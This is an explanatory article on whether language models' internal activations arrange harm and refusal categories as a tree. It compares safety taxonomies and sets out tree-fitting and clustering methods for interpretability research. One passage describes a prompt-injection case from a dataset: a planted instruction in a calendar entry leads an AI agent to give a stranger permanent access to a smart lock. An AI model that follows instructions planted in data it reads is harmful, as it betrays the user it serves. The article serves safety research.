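# Do language models arrange harm and refusal categories as a tree?

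## What are harm categories, and what would it mean for a model to hold them as a tree?

A harm taxonomy is a list of harm types written by people, usually with broad categories divided into narrower ones. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these lists to decide which requests a model should decline and to report where it fails. Many are trees. For example, violence may split into assault and weapons, and weapons into firearms and explosives.

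A model computes long vectors of numbers as it reads a request, and contains no diagram of the categories. Researchers can measure how far apart the vectors for different requests are, and check whether those distances show the same nesting as the written list. Most published studies show that harm categories form groups, but very few test whether the groups form a tree.

### What the lists are for

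*AILuminate* (2025), a paper from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks and standards for the AI industry, sorts 12 hazards into three groups: physical, nonphysical and contextual (such as sexual content, which is harmful only in some settings). MLCommons wrote this taxonomy to give companies, academics and regulators a common language for hazards. It also needed its human annotators to follow the same rules, because their judgments supply the correct answers for the automated evaluator. Each chatbot gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, which shows its developer where to work.

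Other taxonomies are flatter or deeper. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses 14 categories on a single level to label 333,963 question-answer pairs. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduces CategoricalHarmfulQA, or CatQA, a dataset with two levels. It has 11 categories taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, each divided into five subcategories, with ten harmful questions for each of the 55 subcategories. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reconciles safety standards, company policies and earlier benchmarks into 15 categories and 57 subcategories. *SALAD-Bench* (2024) has three levels, with 65 categories at the lowest.

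Some of this structure is plainly convenience. Nothing about harm requires every category to have exactly five subcategories.

### Where the lists disagree

For example, a tree of four harm categories could put explosives and firearms under weapons, and identity theft and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or payment details) under fraud. None of the three taxonomies below exactly reproduces this seemingly obvious arrangement.

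| Category | Bhardwaj and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | *AILuminate* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | Illegal Activity, or Physical Harm (weapon making) | Weapons & Mass Harm | Indiscriminate Weapons, if high-yield |
| Firearms | Illegal Activity, or Physical Harm (weapon making) | Weapons & Mass Harm; a separate trafficking entry under Illicit Activity | Nonviolent Crimes |
| Phishing | Fraud/Deception | Fraud & Deception | No entry by name; fraud and hacking are Nonviolent Crimes |
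| Identity theft | Fraud/Deception, with a sample question under Economic Harm | No entry of its own | No entry by name; fraud is a Nonviolent Crime |

The MLCommons list contradicts the example most clearly. It puts illegal firearm manufacture in the same category as fraud and money laundering, under nonphysical hazards, but puts high-yield explosives under physical hazards. A question about making a pistol is therefore closer on that list to a question about a scam than to one about a bomb. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which adapts the MLCommons scheme, also puts phishing, fraud and the illegal weapons trade in one category and weapons of mass destruction in another.

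These differences reflect different principles more than mistakes. MLCommons separates crimes partly by whether the act is violent. *DangerLens* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) regrouped the categories of many benchmarks into eight, sorted by the mechanism of the harm or the target it threatens. Translating one scheme into another also loses detail. When *SalamahBench* (2026) mapped other benchmarks onto the MLCommons list, separate categories for financial crimes, digital crimes, code misuse and controlled items all became Nonviolent Crimes.

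Even within one list, a request often fits several categories. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, merged nine datasets under 15 categories and relabelled all the data. Of 16,423 unsafe conversations, 5,776 (35.17%) fell under two or more categories. In one, a user asks an AI agent to look up a doctor's appointment, the calendar entry contains a planted instruction, and the agent follows it, giving a stranger permanent access to a smart lock. This conversation falls under agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. Ji and colleagues also warn that their categories are not exclusive, and report a correlation of 0.408 between discrimination and hate speech.

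Forcing one label onto an item that involves several harms distorts classifier scores. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) relabelled a single-label test set, allowing several labels per item. The category counts shifted clearly, and some apparent false alarms turned out to be correct detections of a second harm.

In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) argue that a better list could not avoid the overlaps, at least for reasons to refuse, because for almost any set of categories someone can write a request that belongs to all of them. If a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image, for example, the model should not produce it and also cannot. The researchers kept their taxonomy as a tree, with 992 leaves, but gave up on making its branches mutually exclusive. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024),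 an earlier version of its list, MLCommons instead wrote rules for settling conflicts between hazards.

*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, replaces the single tree with three independent axes for classifying each failure: where the risk came from (8 categories), how the agent failed (14) and what damage followed (10). Together the axes form a grid, which has a different geometry from a tree. If a model's activations reflected attributes like these, a tree would be the wrong structure to look for, even if the written taxonomy were a tree.

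### Topic, harm and the reason for refusing

The word "category" can refer to at least three things: the topic of a request, such as explosives; the harm an answer could do, such as injury to bystanders; and the reason for a refusal, if the model declines. A question about how quarry workers time their blasts has little in common with a question about bombing a building except the topic.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated harm from topic by writing matched pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt is a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis at scale in a hidden indoor operation, and the second is the same request for heirloom tomatoes. The wording and form are almost identical, but only the first prompt has harmful intent.

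A harmless topic can still lead to a harmful answer. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied harms to people with disabilities and included everyday questions such as how a blind person can cook an egg. An answer that tells the person to touch the hot pan is dangerous, but a list of forbidden topics would miss it. People also disagree about such cases: the two annotators assigned to each response split on 27.2% of the 525 responses.

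The reverse, a malicious prompt that gets a safe response, is more common. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven models. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe, so the label on a prompt is a poor guide to whether the response was harmful.

Reasons for refusing cut across both topic and harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) distinguish requests that break a safety or content policy, requests beyond the model's abilities, and requests too vague or incomplete to answer. They treat mistaken refusals of harmless requests separately. A model might decline a firearms question because the answer is dangerous, because it cannot open the attached video, or because the user forgot to say which part is broken.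 Conversely, illegality is a reason to refuse help with both firearms and identity theft. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports results by harm category and by intent, separating malicious requests from dual-use ones, which seek information that has both legitimate and harmful uses.

The distinction matters for geometry because topic alone can produce neat groups. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ran prompts from five safety benchmarks through a small text-embedding model, which converts sentences into vectors by meaning and never refuses anything. The prompts formed six clusters, with criminal planning next to controlled substances. The separation score was 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. This somewhat overstates the separation, because the researchers chose the settings that scored best and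 reduced the data to two dimensions, which can distort distances. Even so, anyone who finds that a chatbot represents explosives near firearms has to rule out the possibility that the prompts simply use similar words.

### How researchers read a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is typically several thousand numbers long. One prompt therefore produces an activation for every token at every layer, and a researcher must choose which layer and token position to examine.

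The choice of which token to read affects the result. Park and colleagues read the last token of the user's request, where earlier work had located signals of harmfulness. For one of their models, Joad and colleagues read the token just before the reply begins. This later position is better for studying how the model will respond, but worse for studying how it represents the request.

Averaging the activations of all prompts in one category, at a fixed layer and position, gives the category mean. Subtracting the mean of harmless prompts gives the category direction:

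*v*(explosives) = *m*(explosives) − *m*(harmless)

A category's direction depends on which harmless prompts are subtracted. If every category uses the same pool of harmless prompts, the subtraction shifts all the category means by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged. If each category has its own matched harmless prompts, as in the cannabis and tomatoes pair, the subtraction also removes much of the topic. Two studies that report "category directions" can therefore be measuring rather different things.

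Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It does not depend on length, so two directions can have a high cosine similarity even when their category means lie far apart.

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information needed for the classification, but not that the model uses it.

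Steering gets closer to that. The researcher adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs and checks whether its behaviour changes. Park and colleagues did this with harm-category directions, after removing the component common to harmful requests in general. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the direction for hate and harassment raised the share of harmless instructions that the model called potentially harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The direction for illegal activity raised harmful judgments by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless requests. So judging a request harmful and refusing it can be separate processes inside the model, as well as separate concepts.

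A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each type of refusal, Joad and colleagues used one to pick ten features that were active far more often on requests the model rightly refused than on harmless ones it answered. Researchers can then compare the ten features for each category to see whether any are shared, which is another way two categories might be related.

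### Four claims of rising strength

The statement that a model "organises harms hierarchically" can mean any of four things:

1. A classifier can tell the categories apart from the model's activations.
2. Related categories lie closer together than unrelated ones.
3. The distances between categories fit a nested tree.
4. That tree matches the written taxonomy, and the model uses it.

A probe that separates phishing from identity theft supports claim one, but it does not show how the model arranges them. Four categories could all lie at the same distance from one another and still be perfectly distinguishable. Those equal distances do fit a tree, but only a star tree, whose leaves all join at one centre, so claim three requires a nested tree.

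Claim two holds only if explosives lie closer to firearms than to phishing. Researchers often illustrate such results with hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups and draws the merges as a branching diagram. It produces a branching diagram from any set of distances, so the diagram alone cannot establish claim three.

A rectangle shows how claim two can hold while claim three fails. Explosives and firearms are at the ends of one short side, and phishing and identity theft are at the ends of the other. The short sides are 3 units long, the long sides (explosives to phishing and firearms to identity theft) are 4, and the diagonals are 5. Each category is nearest to its partner on the same short side, as claim two requires.

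No tree can produce those distances. In a tree, every path from the weapons branch to the fraud branch runs along the same connecting stretch, so explosives–phishing plus firearms–identity theft must equal explosives–identity theft plus firearms–phishing. In the rectangle, the first total is 8 and the second is 10. The four-point condition is the general form of this test. We would expect a rectangle if two attributes crossed, such as weapons against fraud and many victims against a single victim. Some researchers approach claim three using hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows as quickly as the number of branches in a tree, but they too have to check the distances against alternatives.

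The first half of claim four depends on which taxonomy one picks. Activations that paired explosives with firearms would match Ma and colleagues' taxonomy and conflict with *AILuminate*'s. Four categories are also too few to test the match seriously. They split into two pairs in only three ways, so a random pairing would match the written tree one time in three.

The hardest part to show is that the model uses the tree. Yang and colleagues distinguish recognising a hazard, having access to harmful goals and methods, and selecting a safe response. They trained pairs of models that rarely complied with harmful requests, at about the same rate within each pair. One model in each pair had gone through harmful training before its safety training, and on average hazardous concepts were still easier to access from its activations while it refused. Information that a researcher can read from activations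 therefore doesn't establish what the model will do. To show that the model uses the tree, a researcher would have to intervene, for example by removing whatever its representations of explosives and firearms have in common and checking whether its handling of both changes while its handling of phishing stays the same.

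## How can one tell whether distances come from a tree?

Every test for a tree works on a table of distances, with one row and one column for each category. To build the table, a researcher measures the distance between the means of each pair of categories. The 55 subcategories of CatQA, for example, give 1,485 distances. The researcher then checks whether any tree has path lengths that match all of them.

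### From prompts to distances

The researcher can compare category means or category directions, using Euclidean (straight-line) distance or cosine similarity. With Euclidean distance, means and directions give the same table of distances as long as every direction starts from the same harmless mean.

With cosine similarity the harmless mean does not cancel, so a different set of harmless prompts gives different similarities between the same harm categories.

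In their study of refusals, Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 sets of requests, using 32 prompts from the set and 32 harmless ones. For ten of the sets, the harmless prompts came from the same pool. The cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, though several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

A cosine of 0.5 sounds like moderate resemblance, but categories with no structure at all can produce it. Suppose the means for explosives, phishing and harmless prompts all lie at the same distance *s* from one another. The dot product of the two category directions depends only on the three distances:

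*v*(explosives) · *v*(phishing) = ½ [*d*(explosives, harmless)² + *d*(phishing, harmless)² − *d*(explosives, phishing)²] = ½*s*²

Each direction has length *s*, so dividing the dot product by *s*² gives a cosine of 0.5. The cosine is the same for any number of categories if all the means, including the harmless one, are equally far apart. This arrangement is a regular simplex (a regular tetrahedron when there are four points), and it contains no groups.

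The cosines also change if only the harmless mean moves. If the categories stay *s* apart but the harmless mean is 2*s* from each of them, every cosine rises to 0.875. A high average cosine may therefore show only that harmful prompts as a whole differ from harmless ones.

Chance can produce the same pattern. If we split one set of prompts at random into a "harmless" group and several fake categories of equal size, their averages would differ only by sampling error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these errors tend to be nearly perpendicular, so the averages would form a rough simplex. The directions from the harmless average to the fake categories' averages would then have pairwise cosines near 0.5. The informative part of a cosine table is therefore which pairs lie well above or below the rest. Where they had enough data, Joad and colleagues checked that a category's direction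 was stable by building independent batches of prompts for it.

### The four-point condition

A tree metric is a set of distances that equal path lengths between points on a tree with weighted branches. Trying every tree is impractical because 11 categories can form 34,459,425 different fully branching trees. Pachter and Sturmfels (2008), in *The Mathematics of Phylogenomics*, describe a shortcut that biologists use to build family trees of species from genetic distances. Any four categories can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within its pairs. The distances fit a tree exactly when, for every four categories, the two largest of these three sums are equal.

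Suppose the distances within a branch (explosives to firearms, and phishing to identity theft) are 2, and all distances across branches are 4. The sums are:

- explosives–firearms plus phishing–identity theft: 2 + 2 = 4
- explosives–phishing plus firearms–identity theft: 4 + 4 = 8
- explosives–identity theft plus firearms–phishing: 4 + 4 = 8

The two largest sums are equal, so a tree fits. Each category has its own branch of length 1, and an inner branch of length 2 connects the weapons pair to the fraud pair.

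Measured distances almost never satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers measure how badly they violate it. For a set of four items, Gromov delta is half the gap between the two largest sums. *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity* (Houedry, Martin-Baillon and colleagues, 2025) defines the delta of a whole table as the largest value over all sets of four, which is zero when the distances fit a tree exactly.

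If the distance from explosives to phishing falls from 4 to 3, the sums become 4, 7 and 8, and delta is 0.5. No tree fits these distances exactly, but changing each of the four distances across the branches by 0.25 is enough to make them fit one.

If all six distances equal 4, all three sums are 8 and delta is again zero, but the tree is a star, with no inner branch. A low delta alone therefore does not establish nesting, and a study must also report the length of the inner branches. With four categories, the length of the inner branch is half the difference between the average of the two larger sums and the smallest sum. Mihaescu, Levy and Pachter use twice this length in *Why Neighbor-Joining Works* to measure how strongly two pairs separate.

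| Distances | Three sums | Delta | Inner branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 within a branch, 4 across | 4, 8, 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Same, but explosives–phishing is 3 | 4, 7, 8 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| All equal to 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rectangle with sides 3 and 4 | 6, 8, 10 | 1 | 1.5 |

For the rectangle and the altered table, the inner branch is only an estimate, since no tree fits exactly.

A straight line can pass both checks. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, note that points on a line always satisfy the four-point condition. If four harm categories differed only in severity and sat at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale, the sums would be 2, 4 and 4. Delta would be zero and the inner branch would have length 1. The tree would be a single path, and the outer branches of the two middle categories would have length zero. A researcher therefore has to look at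 the outer branches too, to avoid mistaking a severity scale for a taxonomy.

### Delta for a large table

Delta has the same units as the distances, so doubling every activation doubles delta. *Learning phylogenetic trees as hyperbolic point configurations* (2021) illustrates this with squares, whose delta grows without limit as their sides lengthen. Dividing delta by the largest distance in the table makes results from different layers or models easier to compare. In the altered example this gives 0.5 / 4 = 0.125.

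A bigger difficulty is that delta depends only on the set of four that fits a tree worst. The 55 subcategories of CatQA form 341,055 sets of four, and a single odd one can determine the result. *Average Gromov hyperbolicity and the Parisi ansatz* (2019) therefore studies an average over sets of four, and *Fitting trees to ℓ₁-hyperbolic distances* (2024) defines a family of such averages. But an average can look good even when one part of the taxonomy fits badly, because most of the other sets fit well.

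Comparing individual prompts instead of category means produces far more sets of four. With 5,000 prompts there would be about 26 trillion, so researchers have to sample them. Houedry and colleagues warn that sampling can miss rare violations. In their example, four extra points lie far from a large tree. Those points may determine delta, but a small random sample will probably not include them.

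Sampling works better for distinguishing a tree metric from a table of distances that would need a sizeable fraction of its entries changed to become one. *Nearly Tight Bounds on Testing of Metric Properties* (Bao, Kannan and Waingarten, 2024) gives a method for this, and the number of points it needs depends on that fraction, not on the size of the table. However, the method tests for exact equality, so ordinary measurement noise in real activations would be enough to make a table fail the test.

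Even a small delta guarantees little when there are many categories. Gromov proved that a table of *n* points always has a tree whose distances fall short of the measured ones by at most 2 × delta × log₂(*n* − 2). With 55 categories and a delta of 0.5, the permitted error is about 5.7. If the largest distance is 4, as in the example above, the permitted error is larger than any distance in the table, so the bound guarantees nothing. *Average Gromov hyperbolicity and the Parisi ansatz* notes that the bound's logarithmic growth is unavoidable. For a taxonomy of realistic size, it is safer to build a tree and report directly how far its distances are from the measured ones.

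### Why clustering always returns a tree

Hierarchical clustering, the most common way to build a tree, produces a restricted kind in which every category is the same distance below the root. The distances between categories on such a tree are ultrametric, meaning that among any three categories, the two largest distances are equal. The original example follows this rule, since explosives and firearms are 2 apart and each is 4 from phishing.

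Many tree metrics are not ultrametric. If the branch leading to explosives grows from 1 to 2, explosives is 3 from firearms and 5 from phishing, while firearms is still 4 from phishing. The two largest distances now differ, so the distances are not ultrametric, but they still fit a tree perfectly. This could easily happen with real prompts, for example if the explosives questions used unusual chemical vocabulary that moved their mean away from all the others.

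Average linkage, a popular form of clustering, works as follows:

1. Start with each category as its own cluster.
2. For every two clusters, average the distances between the members of one and the members of the other.
3. Merge the two clusters with the smallest average, and record that average as the height of the merge.
4. Repeat until one cluster remains.

Linkage-based hierarchical clustering always joins *n* categories in *n* − 1 merges, and no step checks whether the data are hierarchical. Martínez-Pérez (2013) explains in *Gromov-Hausdorff stability of linkage-based hierarchical clustering methods* that these methods turn any finite set of distances into a dendrogram (a branching diagram with a height for each merge), and that every dendrogram corresponds to an ultrametric.

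In the altered example, where explosives and phishing are 3 apart, average linkage merges the weapons pair and the fraud pair at height 2 each, then joins the two pairs at 3.75. The diagram looks regular because averaging hides the unusually short distance. The rectangle gives merges at 3, 3 and 4.5, and its diagram has the same shape. A star with a little measurement noise also produces merges in some order, all at nearly the same height. A reader who ignores the heights would see nested families in all three.

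Repeating the clustering with a different linkage rule is a partial safeguard. Single linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their closest members, and complete linkage by their farthest. According to *On Hamming-Lipschitz Type Stability of the Subdominant (Minmax) Ultrametric* (2026), single linkage gives the largest ultrametric that never exceeds the measured distances. In the altered example, the final merge happens at 3 under single linkage and at 4 under complete linkage. If the original distances were ultrametric, all the rules would merge the clusters at the same distances.

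Joad and colleagues tried both average and complete linkage. The two methods agreed when the diagram was cut into two groups. With three or more groups, they differed slightly on the requests from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. XSTest was also the only set with separate harmless prompts, and this different baseline may partly explain the disagreement. The researchers chose two groups because that cut had the best silhouette score, which compares each item's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. This cut describes only the top split of a tree, so it doesn't test the lower levels.

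### Neighbor-joining

Biologists often prefer neighbor-joining, which allows branches of unequal length. For *n* categories, it computes a score for every pair:

*Q*(*i*, *j*) = (*n* − 2) *d*(*i*, *j*) − (sum of all distances from *i*) − (sum of all distances from *j*)

The pair with the lowest score, *i* and *j*, joins at a new junction. The distance from that junction to any other category *k* is ½ [*d*(*i*, *k*) + *d*(*j*, *k*) − *d*(*i*, *j*)]. The junction then replaces the pair, and the process repeats.

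The two subtracted sums correct for categories that are far from everything. Suppose explosives and phishing have branches of length 1, firearms and identity theft have branches of length 4, and the inner branch has length 1. The distances are then:

| | Firearms | Phishing | Identity theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Firearms | | 6 | 9 |
| Phishing | | | 5 |

The smallest distance is between explosives and phishing, so average linkage wrongly merges them first. Neighbor-joining scores the weapons pair and the fraud pair at −24 each and every other pair at −22, and recovers the right tree.

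This matters for activations because researchers rarely have equally good estimates for every category. An average over few prompts has more random error, which on average adds the same amount to the squared distance between its category and every other one, as if the category's own branch were longer. Mihaescu and colleagues show that lengthening a category's branch does not change which pairs neighbor-joining selects. The added length also cancels in the four-point condition, since each of the three sums contains every category once. It does not cancel in average linkage, so a category can end up on the edge of the diagram just because it has few examples.

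Neighbor-joining is guaranteed to find the right tree if every measured distance is off by less than half the length of the tree's shortest branch, and it often succeeds with larger errors. But like clustering, it returns a tree for any data. It pairs explosives with firearms when given the rectangle. All the scores tie for a perfect star, so with real data the pairing would depend on noise.

Houedry and colleagues note that neighbor-joining does not guarantee that its tree distances will stay close to the original ones. Their own method, DeltaZero, first adjusts the distances to lower delta while keeping them close to the measurements, then builds a tree. With any method, the largest remaining error is a better guide to the fit than the diagram.

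### What cophenetic correlation measures

Researchers often summarise the fit of a dendrogram with the cophenetic correlation. The cophenetic distance between two categories is the height at which they first join the same cluster. The cophenetic correlation is the Pearson correlation between these heights and the measured distances. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) uses it to measure hierarchy but warns that it depends on the distance measure and the clustering method.

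The worked examples show why a high score is weak evidence. With average linkage, the scores are:

| Distances | Does a tree fit exactly? | Cophenetic correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 within a branch, 4 across | Yes | 1.00 |
| Same, but explosives–phishing is 3 | No | 0.92 |
| Rectangle with sides 3 and 4 | No | 0.87 |
| Tree with branches of length 1 and 4 | Yes | 0.73 |

No tree can produce the rectangle's distances, yet they have a higher cophenetic correlation than those of a perfect tree with uneven branches. This is because cophenetic correlation measures closeness to an ultrametric, and the rectangle's distances are closer to one.

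The score also depends on the choice of linkage. Average linkage was among the methods with higher correlations in the comparisons in *Versatile linkage* (2019), so scores from studies that use different linkages may not be comparable. No universal threshold defines a good score, but a researcher can get a reference point by running the same procedure on random vectors with the same number of categories.

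The term also refers to the correlation between the merge heights of two dendrograms, which *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses to check whether groupings stay the same across models and tasks. For harm categories, the same calculation could compare dendrograms from two halves of the prompts. A high correlation would show that the dendrogram is repeatable, but not that the distances come from a tree, because distances from a rectangle would give repeatable dendrograms too.

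### Checking the match with a written taxonomy

Researchers can also use cophenetic distances to compare a model with a tree that people wrote. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) does this for languages, correlating distances on a tree built from a model's representations with distances on a reference tree of language families. For harm categories, a researcher could assign a distance of 2 to each pair in the same branch of the written tree and 4 to each pair in different branches, then correlate these with the measured distances.

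The next step is to find out how high the correlation would be by chance, usually with a Mantel test, which *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) describes step by step. The researcher shuffles the category names on one of the two tables, without changing the distances, and recomputes the correlation. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that match the taxonomy at least as well as the real names do.

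This test cannot provide convincing evidence for a small taxonomy. Four categories can be paired in only three ways, so the p-value can never fall below one in three. Eight categories can be paired in 105 ways, which allows a p-value just under 0.01.

A low p-value rules out only the possibility that the names are unrelated to the distances. If a model grouped explosives with firearms and phishing with identity theft, but had no higher levels, a taxonomy with several levels could still fit the distances much better than shuffled versions do, because its lowest level was right.

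More specific shuffles can test each level of the tree separately. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) compared trees of ordinary concepts with model vectors using two kinds of shuffle. One reassigned vectors across the whole vocabulary. The other rearranged vectors only within each small tree, which is a stricter comparison because the set of concepts stays the same. A harm study could similarly keep each family of subcategories intact and shuffle which families share a broad category. If the real arrangement fit the distances no better than the shuffled ones, the upper level of the taxonomy would have no support.

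Shuffling names also cannot separate harm from other things that differ between categories. If all the weapons prompts came from one dataset and all the fraud prompts from another, the test would give a low p-value even if the model responded only to each dataset's style.

### Trees fit into flat space

Any tree fits exactly into ordinary flat space if one uses squared distances, so a hierarchy does not require hyperbolic space. *Phylogenetic Trees and Euclidean Embeddings* (Layer and Rhodes, 2016) gives a simple construction. One picks a starting point on the tree and gives each branch its own axis, perpendicular to all the others. To place a category, one follows the path to it from the starting point and, for each branch on the path, moves along that branch's axis by the square root of the branch's length.

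In the original example, the inner branch has length 2 and the other four have length 1. Starting from the junction between explosives and firearms, the coordinates are:

| | Explosives axis | Firearms axis | Inner axis | Phishing axis | Identity theft axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firearms | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phishing | 0 | 0 | √2 | 1 | 0 |
| Identity theft | 0 | 0 | √2 | 0 | 1 |

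By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from explosives to firearms is 1 + 1 = 2, and from explosives to phishing it is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. These squared distances equal the distances on the tree.

The n categories at the ends of a tree fit in at most n − 1 dimensions. CatQA's 55 subcategories would need at most 54, and a typical activation has several thousand. The axes don't have to be exactly perpendicular. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) showed in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* that random directions work approximately, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. They were explaining an earlier finding about BERT, a language model from 2018, that squared distances between its word vectors, after a linear transformation, roughly matched distances in a sentence's grammatical tree.

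A model could therefore represent a harm taxonomy by adding vectors, without needing a curved space. If the mean vectors for explosives and firearms each combined a shared "weapons" vector with a vector of their own, their squared distances would form a tree.

The construction also explains the cosine of 0.5 in another way. Layer and Rhodes prove that the dot product of two directions from the same starting point equals the length of the path they share. On a star with equal branches, where harmless prompts are one of the leaves, the paths from harmless to explosives and from harmless to phishing share only the first branch, which is half of each path, so the cosine is 0.5.

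With squared distances, the four-point condition requires the line from explosives to firearms to be perpendicular to the line from phishing to identity theft. Unrelated lines in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so a low delta is easy to get, and most of the evidence comes from the inner branches. A clear violation would need a systematic parallel between the pairs. For example, explosives would differ from firearms in the same way that phishing differs from identity theft if the four categories were combinations of two independent attributes.

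Plain and squared distances can give different results for the same activations. The four categories on a severity scale fit a tree perfectly by plain distance, but their squared distances give sums of 2, 8 and 10 and a delta of 1. The reverse happens with the uneven tree from the neighbor-joining example. If its branch lengths describe squared distances, delta is zero and the inner branch has length 1. Taking square roots to get plain distances raises delta to 0.08 and shortens the estimated inner branch to 0.17, so the violation is about half as large as the branch.

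The original, balanced example passes whether or not its distances are squared. Its distances are ultrametric, which depends only on which distances are larger and which are equal, so squaring preserves the property. Squaring can make other tree metrics fail the four-point condition, because that condition adds distances together. Coenen and colleagues prove that some trees cannot be placed in flat space so that the plain, unsquared distances match the tree distances.

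Researchers can easily choose a distance measure without noticing. Joad and colleagues clustered with 1 minus cosine similarity, which equals half the squared distance between directions after scaling them to length 1. A study that used plain distances between the means would omit both the scaling and the squaring, and could get a different tree from the same activations. Researchers need to choose the measure before they see the result, or report results for both.

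## How do language models represent hierarchies of ordinary concepts?

Most research on hierarchy in language models uses everyday words, which form cleaner hierarchies than any list of harms. For example, an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. In 2024, one group reported that such hierarchies appear in a language model as a simple pattern of right angles. A second group then found the same pattern in random word lists, and later work traced a stricter pattern to ordinary text statistics. Anyone looking for a tree of harm categories has to address both objections.

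Most of these studies take their hierarchy from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and places each group under a broader one. They also examine a different part of the model from most harm studies. A model stores one vector for every token in its vocabulary, known as an unembedding or output vector. To choose the next token, it takes the dot product of its final activation with each output vector, and a higher product means a higher probability:

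P(next token is *y*) ∝ exp(activation · output vector of *y*)

Output vectors do not change once training ends, so "owl" has the same one in every sentence.

### Why the step from animal to bird should be perpendicular

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) start from the requirement that adding a vector for "animal" to the activation should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. Adding a vector *ℓ* changes each word's score by the dot product of *ℓ* with that word's output vector. So every animal word must have the same dot product with *ℓ*(animal), and for all other words the product should be zero. The researchers scale the vector so that this shared dot product equals its squared length.

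The right angle follows from this. The proof is shortest if each concept's vector is the average of its words' output vectors. Birds are animals, so the bird average has the same dot product with *ℓ*(animal) as any other animal word:

*ℓ*(animal) · [*ℓ*(bird) − *ℓ*(animal)] = |*ℓ*(animal)|² − |*ℓ*(animal)|² = 0

The step from animal to bird is therefore perpendicular to the animal vector, but the bird vector, which is the sum of the two, is not. If the animal vector has length 3 and the step has length 4, the bird vector has length 5, and its cosine with the animal vector is 0.6.

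The same holds at lower levels of the hierarchy. The step from bird to owl is perpendicular to the step from animal to bird, and the line from bird to fish is perpendicular to the animal vector. This resembles embedding a tree in flat space by giving each branch its own axis, so that squared distances in the space match distances in the tree. But the theorem does not cover pairs of lines in separate branches, such as owl to eagle and trout to salmon, and the four-point condition for squared distances depends on those pairs.

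Park, Choe and colleagues also predict that the vectors for sibling concepts form a simplex if the model can produce any mix of probabilities for those concepts. The vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish would then form a tetrahedron, though not necessarily a regular one.

### Why the vectors need rescaling first

Whether two output vectors are perpendicular depends on how the axes are scaled, which the model's behaviour does not determine. The probabilities depend only on dot products between activations and output vectors. If we doubled every output vector along one axis and halved every activation along it, the predictions would stay the same, but the angles between output vectors would change.

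To fix the scale, Park, Choe and colleagues use whitening. They subtract the mean output vector, then rescale the space so that the vocabulary as a whole has the same variance in every direction:

*g*(*y*) = Cov(*γ*)^(−1/2) [*γ*(*y*) − mean(*γ*)]

Here *γ*(*y*) is a word's original output vector and *g*(*y*) is the whitened one. The motivation for whitening comes from earlier work in which some of the same researchers wanted concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it describes, to be perpendicular. Whitening was their estimate of the scale that achieves this.

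The method works only for the final layer, because that is where the model combines activations with output vectors. The researchers call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question. Studies of harm categories mostly use internal layers, where the procedure does not directly apply.

### The test on WordNet

The first version of the study used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. The researchers kept every WordNet concept with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, counting plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. This left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. For each concept, they looked for a direction along which its words had a large average and a small spread.

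Each direction was fitted on 80% of the concept's words and tested on the other 20%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the concept and 0 for everything else. The unseen words scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. Concept vectors had high cosines with the vectors of their broader categories, so a table of cosines showed the outline of the WordNet hierarchy. Successive steps down the hierarchy were close to perpendicular.

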